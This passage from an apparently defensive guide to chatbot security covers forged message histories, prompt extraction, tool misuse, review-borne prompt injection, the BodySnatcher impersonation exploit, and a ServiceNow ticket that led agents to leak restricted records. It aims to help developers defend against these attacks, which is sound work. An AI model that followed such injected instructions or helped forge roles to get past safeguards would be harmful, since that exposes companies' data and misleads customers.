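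Histories can also contain tool calls and results. A forged result could falsely indicate that an order lookup had found a damaged delivery. *Trusted Message History*, from the documentation for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, warns of a more direct danger in the toolkit's Python version. If the history ends with a tool call, the software runs the tool without calling the model, so whoever wrote the history chooses the tool and its settings.

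Some toolkits accept the browser's version of the conversation and try to remove the dangerous parts, which has proved difficult. Pydantic AI, another agent toolkit, removed unfinished tool calls that the model had never made. But it selected which message to inspect before it finished cleaning the history, so a forged call could get through. Rapid7, a security company, explains that the forged call could then run a tool on the server and bypass any safeguard attached to the model's turn. Tools that required a person's approval did not run this way. OSV's *CVE-2026-65975* (2026), an entry in a public database of software faults, lists the disclosure date as July 29 and the severity as medium, at 6.5 out of 10.

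Pydantic AI had two other faults of this kind in 2026. One, recorded by GCVE (2026), let a submitted history make the server send requests to addresses it should not contact. The other, described in NVD's *CVE-2026-54249 Detail*, let a history refer to files in the application's own cloud storage. Aikido, a security firm, reports that AI SDK versions up to 6.0.169 silently accepted system messages among those supplied by the caller. AI SDK's agent component now rejects them unless the developer allows them.

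Discarding the conversation history sent by the browser is safer than cleaning it. Microsoft recommends that the server accept only the text of the new message, attach the user label itself and build everything else from the company's records. The browser should not choose the tools either, because their descriptions are also part of the model's input.

Developers can make the labels unreliable themselves, for instance by pasting a customer's chosen nickname into the system prompt. CodeQL, which scans source code for faults, checks for this. Its documentation advises developers to leave user text under the user label or, if the system prompt must vary, to accept only values from a fixed list.

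### Signing the history

A company that keeps the conversation in the browser can still detect changes to it. Before sending the history out, the server uses a secret key to calculate a short code, or signature, from the text and its labels. When the history comes back, the server repeats the calculation. If anyone has altered a word or a label, the codes will differ, and nobody without the key can produce a matching one.

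The signature should cover the whole history in order, including the labels, the conversation ID and the customer's account. If the server signs each message separately, a user can delete or reorder messages, or insert a genuine one from another chat. Signatures only help if the server enforces them. Eurostar's chatbot attached them to some messages, but CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* reports that the server's checks were weak.

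*aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes a signature for each new message that covers the user, session, content, time and a single-use random number. The server rejects a message if it has already seen the number or, by default, if the timestamp is off by more than 300 seconds. A copied message therefore fails even though its signature is genuine. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) addresses a different attacker, a dishonest service that relays messages between an agent and its model. Its encryption ties each message to a session, turn and direction, so the relay can't reuse an old message or insert it elsewhere.

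A signed history can still be out of date. After receiving a refund, a customer could send back the signed version from just before it and ask again. To catch this, the server has to store at least the number of the latest turn, which loses much of the benefit of storing nothing. Either way, the refund code should check the order record for an earlier refund, because the chat history may omit refunds that the payment system has recorded.

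Even when the stored history is intact, a user can type a fake one into a message. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) shows that a model may treat a made-up conversation inside a single user message as if the earlier turns had really happened. Storing the history on the server at least ensures that the fake arrives under the user label, where the model's training has some chance of working against it.

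### System prompts and tools on live sites

Kaya and colleagues used the forging fault to find out how site owners had configured their chatbots. They tested 300 randomly chosen sites that ran the most widely used plugin. A plain request for the system prompt worked on 1% of the sites, while a forged system message asking for the same thing worked on 56% and a forged assistant message on 55%. Together, the methods recovered prompts from 219 sites (73%). The researchers kept the prompts private and changed nothing on the sites except for adding entries to their logs.

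About 76% of the prompts closely followed known templates, and 31% were exact copies. Some 97% instructed the chatbot to refuse questions outside its purpose, so most owners had tried to restrict it, or had at least chosen a template that did. Around 5% instructed it to collect names or contact details, which would go to the plugin company and the LLM provider as well as the shop.

Four plugins exposed the owner's system prompt in plain text without any forging. One connected directly to the LLM provider from the visitor's browser and revealed the owner's access key, which anyone could have used to run up charges.

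The leading plugin introduced tools in February 2025. By April, 144 of its chatbots had activated at least one. Forty-three could search the web, 40 could offer appointment links through Calendly, and 10 could send notifications to Slack. Another 42 had tools built by the site's developers for jobs such as tracking orders or passing a customer to a human agent.

### Experiments with roles, prompts and tools

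To measure the effect of these choices, Kaya and colleagues built a chatbot for a seller of reusable water bottles and loaded it with 35 real product pages. They ran it on 11 models, five from OpenAI and three each from Anthropic and Google. They tried each combination of model, prompt, label and attack ten times.

The experiments used three system prompts based on real ones. The basic prompt set few firm limits, the hardened prompt forbade tasks unrelated to the chatbot's role, and the third added an explicit ban on coding to the hardened prompt. The attacker tried to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt, write a short program, or misuse a tool that sent Slack notifications. The chatbot was supposed to use this tool to notify one channel when a customer mentioned certain topics, but the attacker tried to make it post a link in a channel visible to the whole company.

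The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded. Only the OpenAI models allowed extra system messages, so that column covers five models and the others cover all 11.

| Attacker's goal | System prompt | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | Ordinary user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the prompt | Basic | 54 | 41 | 28 |
| Reveal the prompt | Hardened | 60 | 38 | 0 |
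| Reveal the prompt | Hardened, coding banned | 60 | 42 | 1 |
| Write a program | Basic | 98 | 59 | 10 |
| Write a program | Hardened | 62 | 38 | 0 |
| Write a program | Hardened, coding banned | 24 | 15 | 0 |
| Misuse the tool | Basic | 30 | 48 | 37 |
| Misuse the tool | Hardened | 40 | 67 | 38 |
| Misuse the tool | Hardened, coding banned | 60 | 71 | 37 |

Models that resisted ordinary user messages often complied when the attacker forged a system or assistant message. With the basic prompt, the five OpenAI models wrote the program in 98% of attempts with a forged system message, 52% with a forged assistant message and none with a user message. Claude Sonnet 4 never misused the notification tool when the attacker could write only as a user, whichever prompt it had, but it did so every time when the attacker could forge one of its earlier messages.

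Hardening the prompt worked well against the coding request, especially when the prompt named coding, but had almost no effect on tool misuse through user messages. This is probably because writing a program is clearly outside a sales agent's job, while sending notifications is part of it. The attacker changed only the notification's destination and content, and the hardened prompts had no rule about either. The tool's instructions were in a separate block that nobody had hardened.

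Forged messages led to more tool misuse with the hardened prompts than with the basic one. GPT-4o resisted all ten forged system messages with the basic prompt but none with either hardened prompt. Kaya and colleagues don't establish why. They made ten attempts per combination and results differed widely between models, so the increase may be specific to the wording they used.

The choice of model mattered much more than the prompt when attackers could send only user messages. The three Gemini models and Claude 3.5 Haiku misused the tool in every attempt, while the other seven did so in four of 210.

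Kaya and colleagues then had an LLM add explicit rules to the tool instructions, such as using only the configured channel and topics. When they repeated the experiments, attack success rates fell by 40–75%. That is a worthwhile improvement for very little work, but the control is still model-reliant. For this tool, the developer could do better by fixing the channel in code and accepting only topics from a short list. The model could still send a notification at the wrong moment, but it could no longer post the attacker's link.

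### How customer reviews reach the model

Retrieved passages lose their origin labels less noticeably. The plugins' copying tools typically remove a page's HTML structure and keep all the visible text, but that structure is often the only thing separating the retailer's description of a kettle from a stranger's review. When Kaya and colleagues tried the 17 plugins on test pages, 15 copied third-party text in this way.

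To see whether this happened on real shops, the researchers randomly picked 100 that used the leading plugin and had working chatbots. Forty-one let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked the chatbot on each of those 36 shops at most five questions about particular reviewers' complaints. Thirteen gave details that could only have come from the reviews. The true number may be higher, because several chatbots declined to discuss individual customers, and strangers' text can also reach a chatbot through forums, guest posts and support threads.

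These 13 shops were open to indirect prompt injection, but the study does not show that anyone had exploited this. The researchers planted nothing on live sites. Such an injection would persist, however, because the chatbot could retrieve the same review for every customer who asked about the product.

Most of the plugins also gave the copied text a higher-priority role than it should have had. Seven inserted it as system text, four as the chatbot's own words and three as the user's. Only one used the tool role, which has the lowest priority in the instruction hierarchy.

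Kaya and colleagues tested the effect of the label. In their simulated shop, they added a comment to a product page telling the chatbot to search the web for a competing brand. An innocent customer then asked about the product. The attack succeeded if the chatbot ran the search and gave the customer links from the results. The next table gives the percentage of successful attempts, with and without tags marking the start and end of the retrieved text. The row for separate system messages covers only the OpenAI models.

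| Where the retrieved text went | Basic prompt | Basic prompt, with tags | Hardened prompt | Hardened prompt, with tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the system prompt | 41 | 39 | 35 | 30 |
| Separate system message | 38 | 8 | 24 | 2 |
| Assistant message | 15 | 18 | 10 | 21 |
| User message | 31 | 24 | 38 | 31 |
| Tool message | 13 | 9 | 6 | 9 |

Putting the text in a tool message was the safest choice across all 11 models, and it takes a developer almost no work. Adding it to the system prompt was especially dangerous with some of the more capable models, perhaps because they follow system instructions more faithfully. With the basic prompt and no tags, Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed the planted comment in nine of ten attempts when the comment was in the system prompt and in one of ten when it was in a tool message.

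Tags are less reliable. They helped the OpenAI models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro with the hardened prompt obeyed the comment in seven of ten attempts when the tool message was tagged, compared with three of ten when it was untagged. Developers should test tags on the model they choose.

### What has changed since the study

Kaya and colleagues reported the forging fault to the eight affected developers in October 2024. By December, the leading plugin had moved its histories to the server and adopted hardened prompts. The second most popular plugin began logging a warning when it detected a forged message but still accepted it, because some of its features relied on altering past messages. The other six had not fixed the problem when the paper appeared. The seven unfixed plugins were on about 5,700 sites as of April 2025. The researchers also warned the two leading developers about third-party text,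 and neither had acted.

The experiments used models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Current models may well resist the attacks better, so the percentages are most useful for comparing labels and prompts. The attacks were simple, with one wording for each goal, and a persistent attacker would probably have succeeded more often. One protection has weakened since then. Anthropic's models used to return an error if a request contained an extra system message. AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes a newer option to add system instructions partway through a conversation on Amazon Bedrock, a service that provides access to models including Claude. Developers who relied on the error to stop forged system messages should check whether it still occurs.

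A larger gap is that the study excluded enterprise platforms such as Zendesk and Intercom, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count for them since. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) still uses the study's figure for how many websites have chatbot plugins. Eurostar's case suggests that a large company's chatbot can have the same weakness. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a security firm examined the chatbot and found that users could alter earlier messages.

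*Assessing Task-based Chatbots* (2026) scanned the Python code of 69 chatbots built with Dialogflow, Google's chatbot-building platform. The automated scan flagged 41% of them for settings that accept connections from any network interface and 32% for code that might let an outsider run programs, though some of these warnings may be false alarms. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) examined the web pages of 42 chat platforms for leaks to advertising and analytics trackers. Thirteen of the 25 general-purpose platforms leaked something about the conversation, and 11 of those also gave trackers the user's email address. A company that protects its conversation history from tampering can still disclose it through an unrelated script on the page.

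### Keeping strangers' text apart from the company's

The retailer can start by keeping two document stores, one for its own policies and product descriptions and another for reviews, forum posts and customers' emails. When Dana asks about a refund, the software searches only the retailer's own documents. If she asks whether the kettle is noisy, it may search the reviews too, but it can disable the refund tool for that turn. The software applies these restrictions whether or not the model detects anything suspicious.

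Separating a shop's own text from its visitors' text on an existing website is difficult because a copying tool takes the whole page without distinguishing between them. Kaya and colleagues developed UGCBuster, which groups the page's text by its position in the HTML and uses an LLM to identify groups that look like reviews, comments or questions from visitors. The retailer can then exclude those groups. On three pages from each of ten shops, the tool found the right sections with one false positive and cost about five cents a page. The sample is small, and a reviewer who knew about the tool might be able to influence the LLM's decision, so the retailer should check the results. If the shop stores reviews in their own database table, the developer can leave that table out.

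Excluding every review would make the chatbot less useful to customers who want other buyers' opinions. If the retailer includes reviews, it should insert them under the tool role. Tiptap's *Security recommendations*, written for developers who add AI to a document editor, describes this arrangement and warns that instructions in a tool result can still influence the model. The developer can also run retrieved passages through an input filter, though such filters miss some attacks and flag some harmless text.

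An origin label must also survive copying. When a customer's email becomes part of a ticket and the chatbot later summarises the ticket for staff, the summary still contains content from a stranger, even though the company's software wrote it. *MemLineage* (2026) proposes a signed record for every piece of text that an agent stores. The record names the writer, assigns one of four trust levels from trusted to external, and lists the earlier entries from which the text was derived. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) applies a similar rule to an agent's instructions, so that an instruction derived from another can add restrictions but never remove them. For the retailer, a summary of a customer's email would keep the email's trust level, however many times the software rewrites it.

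These records protect only the routes that use them. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a system that signed an agent's stored memories and rejected any without a valid signature. Forged instructions in a tool result avoided the check, which wasn't applied to tool results. A signature also doesn't show that a text is harmless. If the retailer's software signs a review containing a planted instruction, the signature proves only that the review hasn't changed since.

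Finally, the software should log which passages it retrieved for each answer, with their source, version and role. Only two of the 15 plugins that ingested third-party text displayed this information to site owners; the rest showed the question and the answer. With this log, the retailer could trace the unexpected mention of pineapples to one review, delete that review from both the document store and the website, and find every other conversation that had included it.

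## Identity and permissions across channels

A user label marks a message as written by a person but doesn't identify that person. Even if the retailer stores Dana's conversation correctly, it could still refund her order to someone who only typed her email address. The chatbot's software therefore has to establish who is speaking before it fetches an order or moves money, and the evidence available differs by channel.

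### Which integration, which person, which permissions

When a message comes through Slack, the retailer's server has to determine separately which integration is calling, which person is speaking, and what that person may do. An integration is the software that connects a channel to the chatbot. The server checks the integration's identity using a credential such as a secret key. This check, called channel authentication, stops outsiders from sending fake messages straight to the server. Account linking then matches the Slack user to a member of staff. Finally, the server looks up that person's permissions, which might allow a warehouse worker to read orders but not to issue refunds.

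Verifying the channel, identifying the user and checking their permissions are separate steps, and passing one doesn't guarantee the others. A message that really came through Slack can still be from somebody using a colleague's unlocked laptop, and a correctly identified warehouse worker still has no right to issue refunds. The most dangerous mistake is to treat the integration's key as proof of who the user is, because anyone who obtains the key can then claim to be anyone in the company.

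The system should use ordinary program code to answer all three questions, because a customer who types that she is the shop's manager might get a model to treat her as one, but she can't change the account that the server has attached to her session.

### What each channel proves

| Channel | Evidence that the channel is genuine | Evidence of the person | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
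| Signed-in web session | An encrypted connection to the shop's own server | A session token from an earlier sign-in | Someone steals the token or uses a device left signed in |
| Email | Checks on the sender's domain | The sender's address | Someone forges the address or takes over the mailbox |
| Slack or Teams | A signature or signed token from the platform | The platform's identifier for the user | The software matches the user to the wrong company account |
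| Phone call | The phone network's record of the call | The calling number and answers to security questions | Someone forges the number or has bought the answers |

The web session usually gives the best evidence of identity because the retailer's own server checked the password. It proves that Dana signed in, but not that she is still the one typing.

The owner of an email domain can publish settings that let a receiving mail server test whether a message really came from that domain. These tests catch forged addresses at a well-run domain. They can't catch a fraudster who registers an address that looks like Dana's, because his message does come from the domain it names. The software should therefore compare the whole address with the one on file and ignore the display name. If a message fails the tests, the chatbot should treat its sender as anonymous, but it can still answer a question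 about opening hours.

Slack and Teams let the server verify that the platform sent the message, and they supply a stable identifier for the user. The weak point is usually the link between that identifier and a company account. Many integrations make this link by looking up the email address on the user's profile, which is convenient but requires trusting whoever controls that profile. Shared channels can also include guests and employees of other firms. It is safer to have each person sign in to their company account once and then store the platform's identifiers for the user and the workspace.

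A phone call gives the weakest evidence of a person's identity. Callers can forge the number that appears, and data breaches have put many people's birth dates and postcodes on sale. Matching the caller's voice has become less reliable now that software can imitate voices.

### The weakest route to an action

An action that a chatbot allows on several channels is roughly as secure as the weakest of them. Suppose a customer's delivery address can be changed on the website, by email or by phone, and an impostor has a 0.1% chance of passing as the customer on the website, 1% by email and 5% by phone. An impostor who phones succeeds 5% of the time, however good the website's sign-in is. If he tries all three channels and the attempts are independent, his chance rises to about 6%. Making the website perfect would lower that by less than 0.1 percentage points, while halving the risk on the phone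 would lower it to 3.6%.

The impostor can also combine several channels. If the phone line lets a caller replace the email address on an account, he can replace Dana's with his own and then reset her password on the website. The retailer has to protect changes to contact details at least as strongly as the accounts those changes can unlock.

It helps to set the rules by action instead of by channel. The retailer can give out the returns policy on any channel. A refund to the card used to buy the kettle is fairly safe even with modest evidence of identity, because an impostor gains little by sending Dana her own money. A refund to a new bank account needs strong evidence on every channel, or the retailer can offer it only on the website.

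### BodySnatcher

A fault in ServiceNow's software shows what can happen when a chatbot mishandles identity and permissions. Large organisations use ServiceNow to handle staff requests such as IT tickets. Slack, Teams and other outside software can send messages to its chatbot, Virtual Agent, through an interface. Each integration has a record that holds its secret and the rule for linking its users to ServiceNow accounts.

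ServiceNow's Virtual Agent originally followed fixed scripts, which limited what anyone could do by talking to it. ServiceNow later added AI agents and new integration records that let outside agents reach them. In AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*, the security researcher Aaron Costello describes how he combined three weaknesses in this arrangement into an exploit he named BodySnatcher.

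The new integration records came with the same secret for every customer, which never changed. Anyone who learned it could pass the channel check at any company where those records were active. The secret alone did not identify the caller as a user, so Virtual Agent still treated them as an unknown outsider.

Account linking then removed that limit. The linking rule accepted an email address from any caller who had the shared secret, and required no password or second proof of identity. An outsider who knew an administrator's address could therefore pose as the administrator. The company's single sign-on (one login for many services) and multi-factor authentication (a second proof, such as a code from an app) didn't prevent this because account linking didn't use them.

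Costello calls the risk from these two weaknesses alone "relatively minimal". An attacker could message a human support agent in a trusted colleague's name, perhaps to ask for a favour. But the replies went to an address the attacker didn't control, so he couldn't hold a conversation.

Costello found that the chatbot interface could start any active agent that the linked user had permission to run, even if the company had not deployed the agent to a suitable channel. People who worked with the platform had generally believed that nobody could run an agent from outside without such deployment. One of the example agents that ServiceNow supplied to customers could create records in any database table, including those for users and their roles. In his demonstration, Costello impersonated an administrator, had the agent create a new account with administrator rights, and took over that account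 through the ordinary password reset.

This was also a weakest-channel failure. ServiceNow's dedicated interface for outside agents required an existing account, but the chatbot interface gave access to the same agents without requiring one, so the stricter check protected very little.

Asking for confirmation only protects against an impostor if the request reaches someone else. The agent asked for confirmation before creating each record, but the request went to the user of the conversation, who was the attacker. He couldn't see it, but he sent an approval through the same channel, and the agent accepted it.

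AppOmni reported the fault on October 23, 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on October 30 by replacing the credentials and removing the agent from customers' systems. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that most hosted customers received the fix that day, and that ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited the fault before then. Such evidence might be hard to find, since Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs don't show when someone has impersonated the user. He advised investigators to look for an administrator acting from an unfamiliar network address, or an agent creating an account with an outside email address.

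The public record of the fault, CVE-2025-12420, describes it more narrowly than AppOmni does. AppOmni, which sells security software for ServiceNow, calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability anyone has found. According to GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026), which rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10, the fault could let someone without an account impersonate a user and do what that user was entitled to do. This is compatible with AppOmni's account, since administrators are entitled to create other administrators. But the record's summary mentions neither the shared secret nor the email-only linking, so a company that read only the summary might not think to look for the same design in its own integrations.

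Costello argues that multi-factor authentication at the linking step would have stopped the attack before it reached an agent. A different secret for each customer would have helped less, because an attacker who stole one company's secret could still have impersonated its staff. Removing the agent limited what an impostor could do but did not prevent impersonation, so ServiceNow also needed to change the credentials. Costello considers requiring single sign-on for the newly created account a poor substitute for any of these measures, because an agent with such broad powers could be told to set up another way in.

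### One agent enlisting another

Even perfect identification would not have prevented a problem that Costello found earlier in 2025. AppOmni describes a test in which a real administrator, correctly signed in, ran an agent, and indirect prompt injection through a ticket caused it to do something the administrator had not asked for.

Costello created an account that could open tickets but not read other people's. He used it to open a ticket whose description contained instructions for any AI agent that read it. When the administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent followed the instructions and enlisted a second agent, which could read and change records. The two agents copied the contents of a restricted ticket into Costello's ticket, where his account could read them, even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

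The software enforced its access rules. They would have stopped the ticket's author from opening the restricted ticket, but an agent runs by default with the permissions of whoever starts it, and this one was started by an administrator who could read everything. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email records to an outsider.

Three default settings let the agents find each other. The available language models supported discovery, agents on the same channel automatically joined the same team, and publishing an agent made it discoverable to the others. An administrator could therefore give a harmless agent a route to a powerful one just by putting both on the same channel.

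ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* adds that the company emailed its customers about it, but that the feature was still on by default in early 2026. Costello thinks customers should have to turn it on themselves.

There is a reasonable case for letting agents hand work to each other, since agents with narrow jobs are easier to build and test than one agent that does everything, and they can't share a task otherwise. But that doesn't explain why a ticket's author should be able to direct an administrator's agents. Someone read a record that the access rules barred him from seeing, whether or not each setting worked as designed.

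AppOmni recommends supervised mode for any tool that can change records or send email, so that a person has to approve each action. It advises against enabling a setting that makes all of an agent's tools run without approval if any one of them does. It also recommends separating agents into teams by task and monitoring them for actions that don't fit the original request.

Supervised mode is a better defence against this attack than against BodySnatcher, because the person who sees the request is an honest administrator. The administrator may wonder why categorising a ticket requires copying another one, but may also approve the request without looking, especially after approving many similar ones.

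Putting agents in separate teams limits the damage by keeping powerful agents out of reach. The teams would have to be quite narrow, however, because an agent that can read every ticket and write to any of them could repeat the leak alone.

### The Drift tokens

A chat product can also put a company's data at risk without anyone sending it a misleading message. Drift is a chatbot that companies use on their websites to talk to potential buyers. It passes the information it collects to other services, most often Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. To make this possible, Drift's owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens, which are credentials that let one service act in another without a password. Anyone who has one of these tokens can usually use it.

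Salesloft reported on its *Trust Center* that an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' integrations.

Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thief used the tokens from August 8 to at least August 18 to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. The thief then searched the data for passwords and access keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

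Google at first described the theft as limited to Salesforce. On August 28, it confirmed that the thief had also used tokens for Drift's email integration to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It told every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the product as potentially compromised. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the thief stole valid tokens for hundreds of services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, but Larsen and colleagues confirm misuse only for Salesforce and email.

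SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that Salesloft held the tokens, so each customer's Salesforce data was only as secure as Salesloft's cloud environment. With the tokens, the intruder did not have to fool Drift's language model or break into Salesforce. Most customers probably thought of Drift as another approved app. In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained why it kept the tokens in its cloud environment or how the intruder got into its GitHub account.

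Short-lived access tokens reduce this risk. If a token expires after an hour, a thief who copies it has at most an hour to use it. But many integrations also hold a refresh token, which they use to get new access tokens when the old ones expire, and the Drift thief took refresh tokens too. Shortening the life of access tokens does little to limit a theft if the company stores long-lived refresh tokens beside them. The service can instead issue a new refresh token at each use. If an old one reappears, that would reveal that two parties hold copies, and the service can cancel the whole series.

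A system can also restrict the network addresses from which it accepts a token. According to Salesloft, genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of addresses, while the thief connected from others, many of them in the anonymising network Tor. A customer's system that accepted Drift's token only from Drift's addresses would have rejected those connections. This rule would not stop an intruder who sent requests from inside Drift's own environment.

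Narrow permissions would have helped in either case. A website chatbot that records new sales contacts needs permission to create a contact and perhaps to check whether one exists, but not to export thousands of support cases. The retailer can enforce this by keeping the powerful credential on its own server and giving the chat company access to a small program that only adds contacts. An attacker who broke into the chat company could then fill the database with false contacts but couldn't copy its contents.

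The company should also work out in advance how to revoke each credential. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally by changing its own keys, but customers who had connected services with ordinary access keys had to find and revoke those keys themselves.

### Secrets and account linking

The retailer should give every integration its own secret, so that no two companies or channels share one. If someone steals the Slack secret, the retailer can replace it without disconnecting the phone line, and the thief can't use it against another shop. The server should also restrict what each secret can do. The secret for the public website widget should never be able to start an agent intended for staff, even if the message names an employee.

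To link accounts, users should prove that they control the company account itself. When an employee first messages the chatbot in Slack, it can send them a link to the company's normal sign-in page, where they also complete any second factor. The server then links the two identities and records when and how. AppOmni recommends an authenticator app over text messages for the second factor, because criminals can persuade a phone company to transfer someone's number. It also warns that changing ServiceNow's linking setting has no effect unless the linking script performs the check. A developer should test this by trying to link an account without the second factor.

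When an employee leaves or changes jobs, the retailer also has to remove that person's link or update the permissions behind it. Otherwise, the chatbot may keep giving them their old role's access through Slack after the website has stopped doing so.

### Permissions from the verified user

Once the server has identified the user, every tool should base its permissions on that identity. The order-lookup tool can accept an order number from the model, but it should get the customer's account from the session and check that the order belongs to it. If the model could supply the account number, its output would determine whose orders the tool returns. With the account taken from the session, the lookup fails if a customer gets the chatbot to request a neighbour's order.

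Developers often find it easier to give the chatbot one service account that can see everything and instruct the model to show each person only what they are allowed to see. This turns every access rule into a model-reliant control. ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide* requires an access-control list for each agent, but it also describes a setting that runs an agent as a chosen user. This setting is useful for scheduled jobs with no person present, but in a chatbot it could give every caller that user's permissions.

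Permission to start an agent is separate from permission to access the data it can reach. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted by MIT, notes that ServiceNow has a setting for each. The retailer needs both, because a customer-service trainee might reasonably be allowed to run the refund agent but not to see every customer's payment history.

An action should therefore go ahead only if the person, the channel and the agent all have permission for it. If *P*, *C* and *A* are the sets of actions that each of them allows, then

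*allowed actions* = *P* ∩ *C* ∩ *A*,

where ∩ means the actions common to all of the sets. A manager who may issue refunds of up to £500 on the website might be limited to £30 over the phone. The agent that answers questions about kettles can't issue refunds for anyone.

This rule alone would not have stopped the ticket test, because the administrator, the channel and the agents all had the necessary permissions. David C's advice to limit the model to the permissions of whoever wrote the text adds another set of permissions to the formula. Costello's low-privileged account couldn't read the restricted ticket, so under this limit, an agent that had read his text couldn't read it either. Applied strictly, this limit would also stop useful work, such as an administrator asking an agent to close a customer's ticket when customers can't close their own. The software could require the administrator's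 approval for those actions and block the copying of restricted data into a record that the ticket's author can read.

Unused agents also deserve attention because BodySnatcher relied on one that many customers had probably never chosen to use. AppOmni suggests reviewing new agents before they go live and switching off any idle for more than 90 days.

### Step-up authentication

Step-up authentication requires fresh, stronger proof of identity before a sensitive action. Dana can ask about her kettle in her ordinary session. If she wants to send a refund to a new bank account, the server pauses the request until she approves it in the retailer's app or with a security key.

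BodySnatcher shows why approval should not come through the same conversation as the request. The server has to send the approval request to a device or address that the company verified earlier. If someone has just changed the phone number on the account, the server should use the old contact details or wait a few days before trusting the new ones.

The approval should also state exactly what will happen. A fraudster on the phone to Dana may persuade her to read out a six-digit code by claiming it will cancel a suspicious order. This is harder if her app shows the real amount and the last digits of the account that will receive it. The server should store those details and carry out only that action, and only once. If the model later changes the amount or the destination, the approval no longer applies.

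Step-up requests slow customers down, so the retailer should keep them for actions that could cause losses or be hard to reverse. For staff, these might include exporting customer data, changing someone's role or issuing a refund above the usual limit.

### Separate memory for each user and channel

Many chatbots save notes or past conversations and later put them back into the model's context. This memory needs the same protection as the records it came from. If the retailer stores it under only an email address, an impostor who gets through the weakest channel can ask what Dana discussed last time and receive details she gave while signed in to the website.

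The software should store memory separately for each verified user and each channel, and check both before retrieving anything. A conversation that began anonymously should not be added to Dana's history just because she later signs in on the same computer, which may be a shared one at a library. Notes from the staff Slack channel should stay out of customers' conversations, even when both concern the same order.

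This makes the chatbot more tiresome to use, because Dana may have to explain the cracked lid again if she moves from the website to the phone. The retailer can reduce the repetition by letting her move one conversation to the new channel after she proves her identity there, without giving that channel access to the rest of her history.

A group channel needs a further check, because everyone in it can read the answer. A manager may be allowed to see a customer's address, but if she asks for it in a Slack channel with forty members, the chatbot should reply to her privately.

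## Checking answers and displaying them safely

Output checks examine an answer before the chatbot delivers it, while rendering safeguards limit what a browser or messaging app does with the text. A company needs both, even when a reply goes privately to the right manager. If "You can return it within 60 days" is false, rendering safeguards won't catch the error, because the sentence contains no code. An answer can also pass a check for accuracy and still include a link or image whose address sends customer data to a stranger.

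### Matching known secrets

The simplest output check searches each answer for any string on a fixed list of those that should never leave the company, such as access keys. It is a deterministic control because ordinary program code does the searching. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a check of this kind let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The paper explains that a company can list all its secrets, so the check doesn't depend on listing every way of asking for them, which would be impossible.

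The search fails if the model writes the secret in another form. *The Framing Gap* (2026) describes a test on GPT-4o in which the attacker asked for the secret in disguise, for instance with its characters reordered. A literal match missed the disguised copies. A stronger search first reversed the disguises its designers had anticipated, but a third of the attempts with other disguises still extracted the secret, including every attempt that used one particular disguise.

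Ideally, according to the paper, the system would mark a secret when it enters the context and block any output derived from it, whatever its form. This is difficult with an LLM because each token it generates depends on all the text before it, so a strict rule would block every answer the model gave after reading the secret. Keeping the secret out of the context is more practical.

Paraphrase causes more trouble when the company wants to protect a whole set of instructions. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) tested 46 protected instructions on seven families of models. Asking a model to restate the instructions in a structured file format often produced leak rates above 90%. Some leaks were partial, and a check for the full text would miss them. Checking for short phrases would block ordinary answers, because the retailer's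 refund rules appear both in its system prompt and in its public returns policy.

Some detectors check answers for leaks without access to the secret. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) compares three of these with three that can search for the secret itself. One of the first three flags any answer containing a string such as "code", "pass" or "key". At the retailer, this rule would flag an answer about a postcode or a keyring but miss a secret printed on its own.

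Blocking can also leak information. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) shows that a model's refusal to repeat a piece of text can reveal that the text contains part of the secret. An output check has the same weakness if users can see what triggered it. The retailer should therefore send the same neutral message after every block and, as with input filters, group the blocks by user.

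### Personal data and forbidden content

Personal data is harder to detect than a known secret, because the company can't search every answer for every name and address it holds. Detectors use patterns for data with a fixed form and trained classifiers for the rest. The last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others, so a detector can check whether it is correct. About one random number in ten passes that test, so a long parcel-tracking number will sometimes be flagged by mistake. A pattern will also miss a card number written out in words, and a classifier may miss someone identified only by description, such as "the dentist who lives above the shop".

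A detector can recognise an address but can't determine whether the person asking is entitled to see it, as Dana is to see her own delivery address. The software can compare any address it detects with the account in the session, allow a match and block the rest. This check covers only the data the detector finds, so the retailer still has to stop the chatbot from fetching other customers' records.

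Content classifiers check for kinds of answer the company never wants to send. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the ones in Azure OpenAI, its hosting service for OpenAI's models. They score text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four levels of severity, from safe to high. They would let through a polite promise of a £500 refund, because it falls into none of these categories. To enforce its own rules, the retailer would have to train another classifier or use a model judge.

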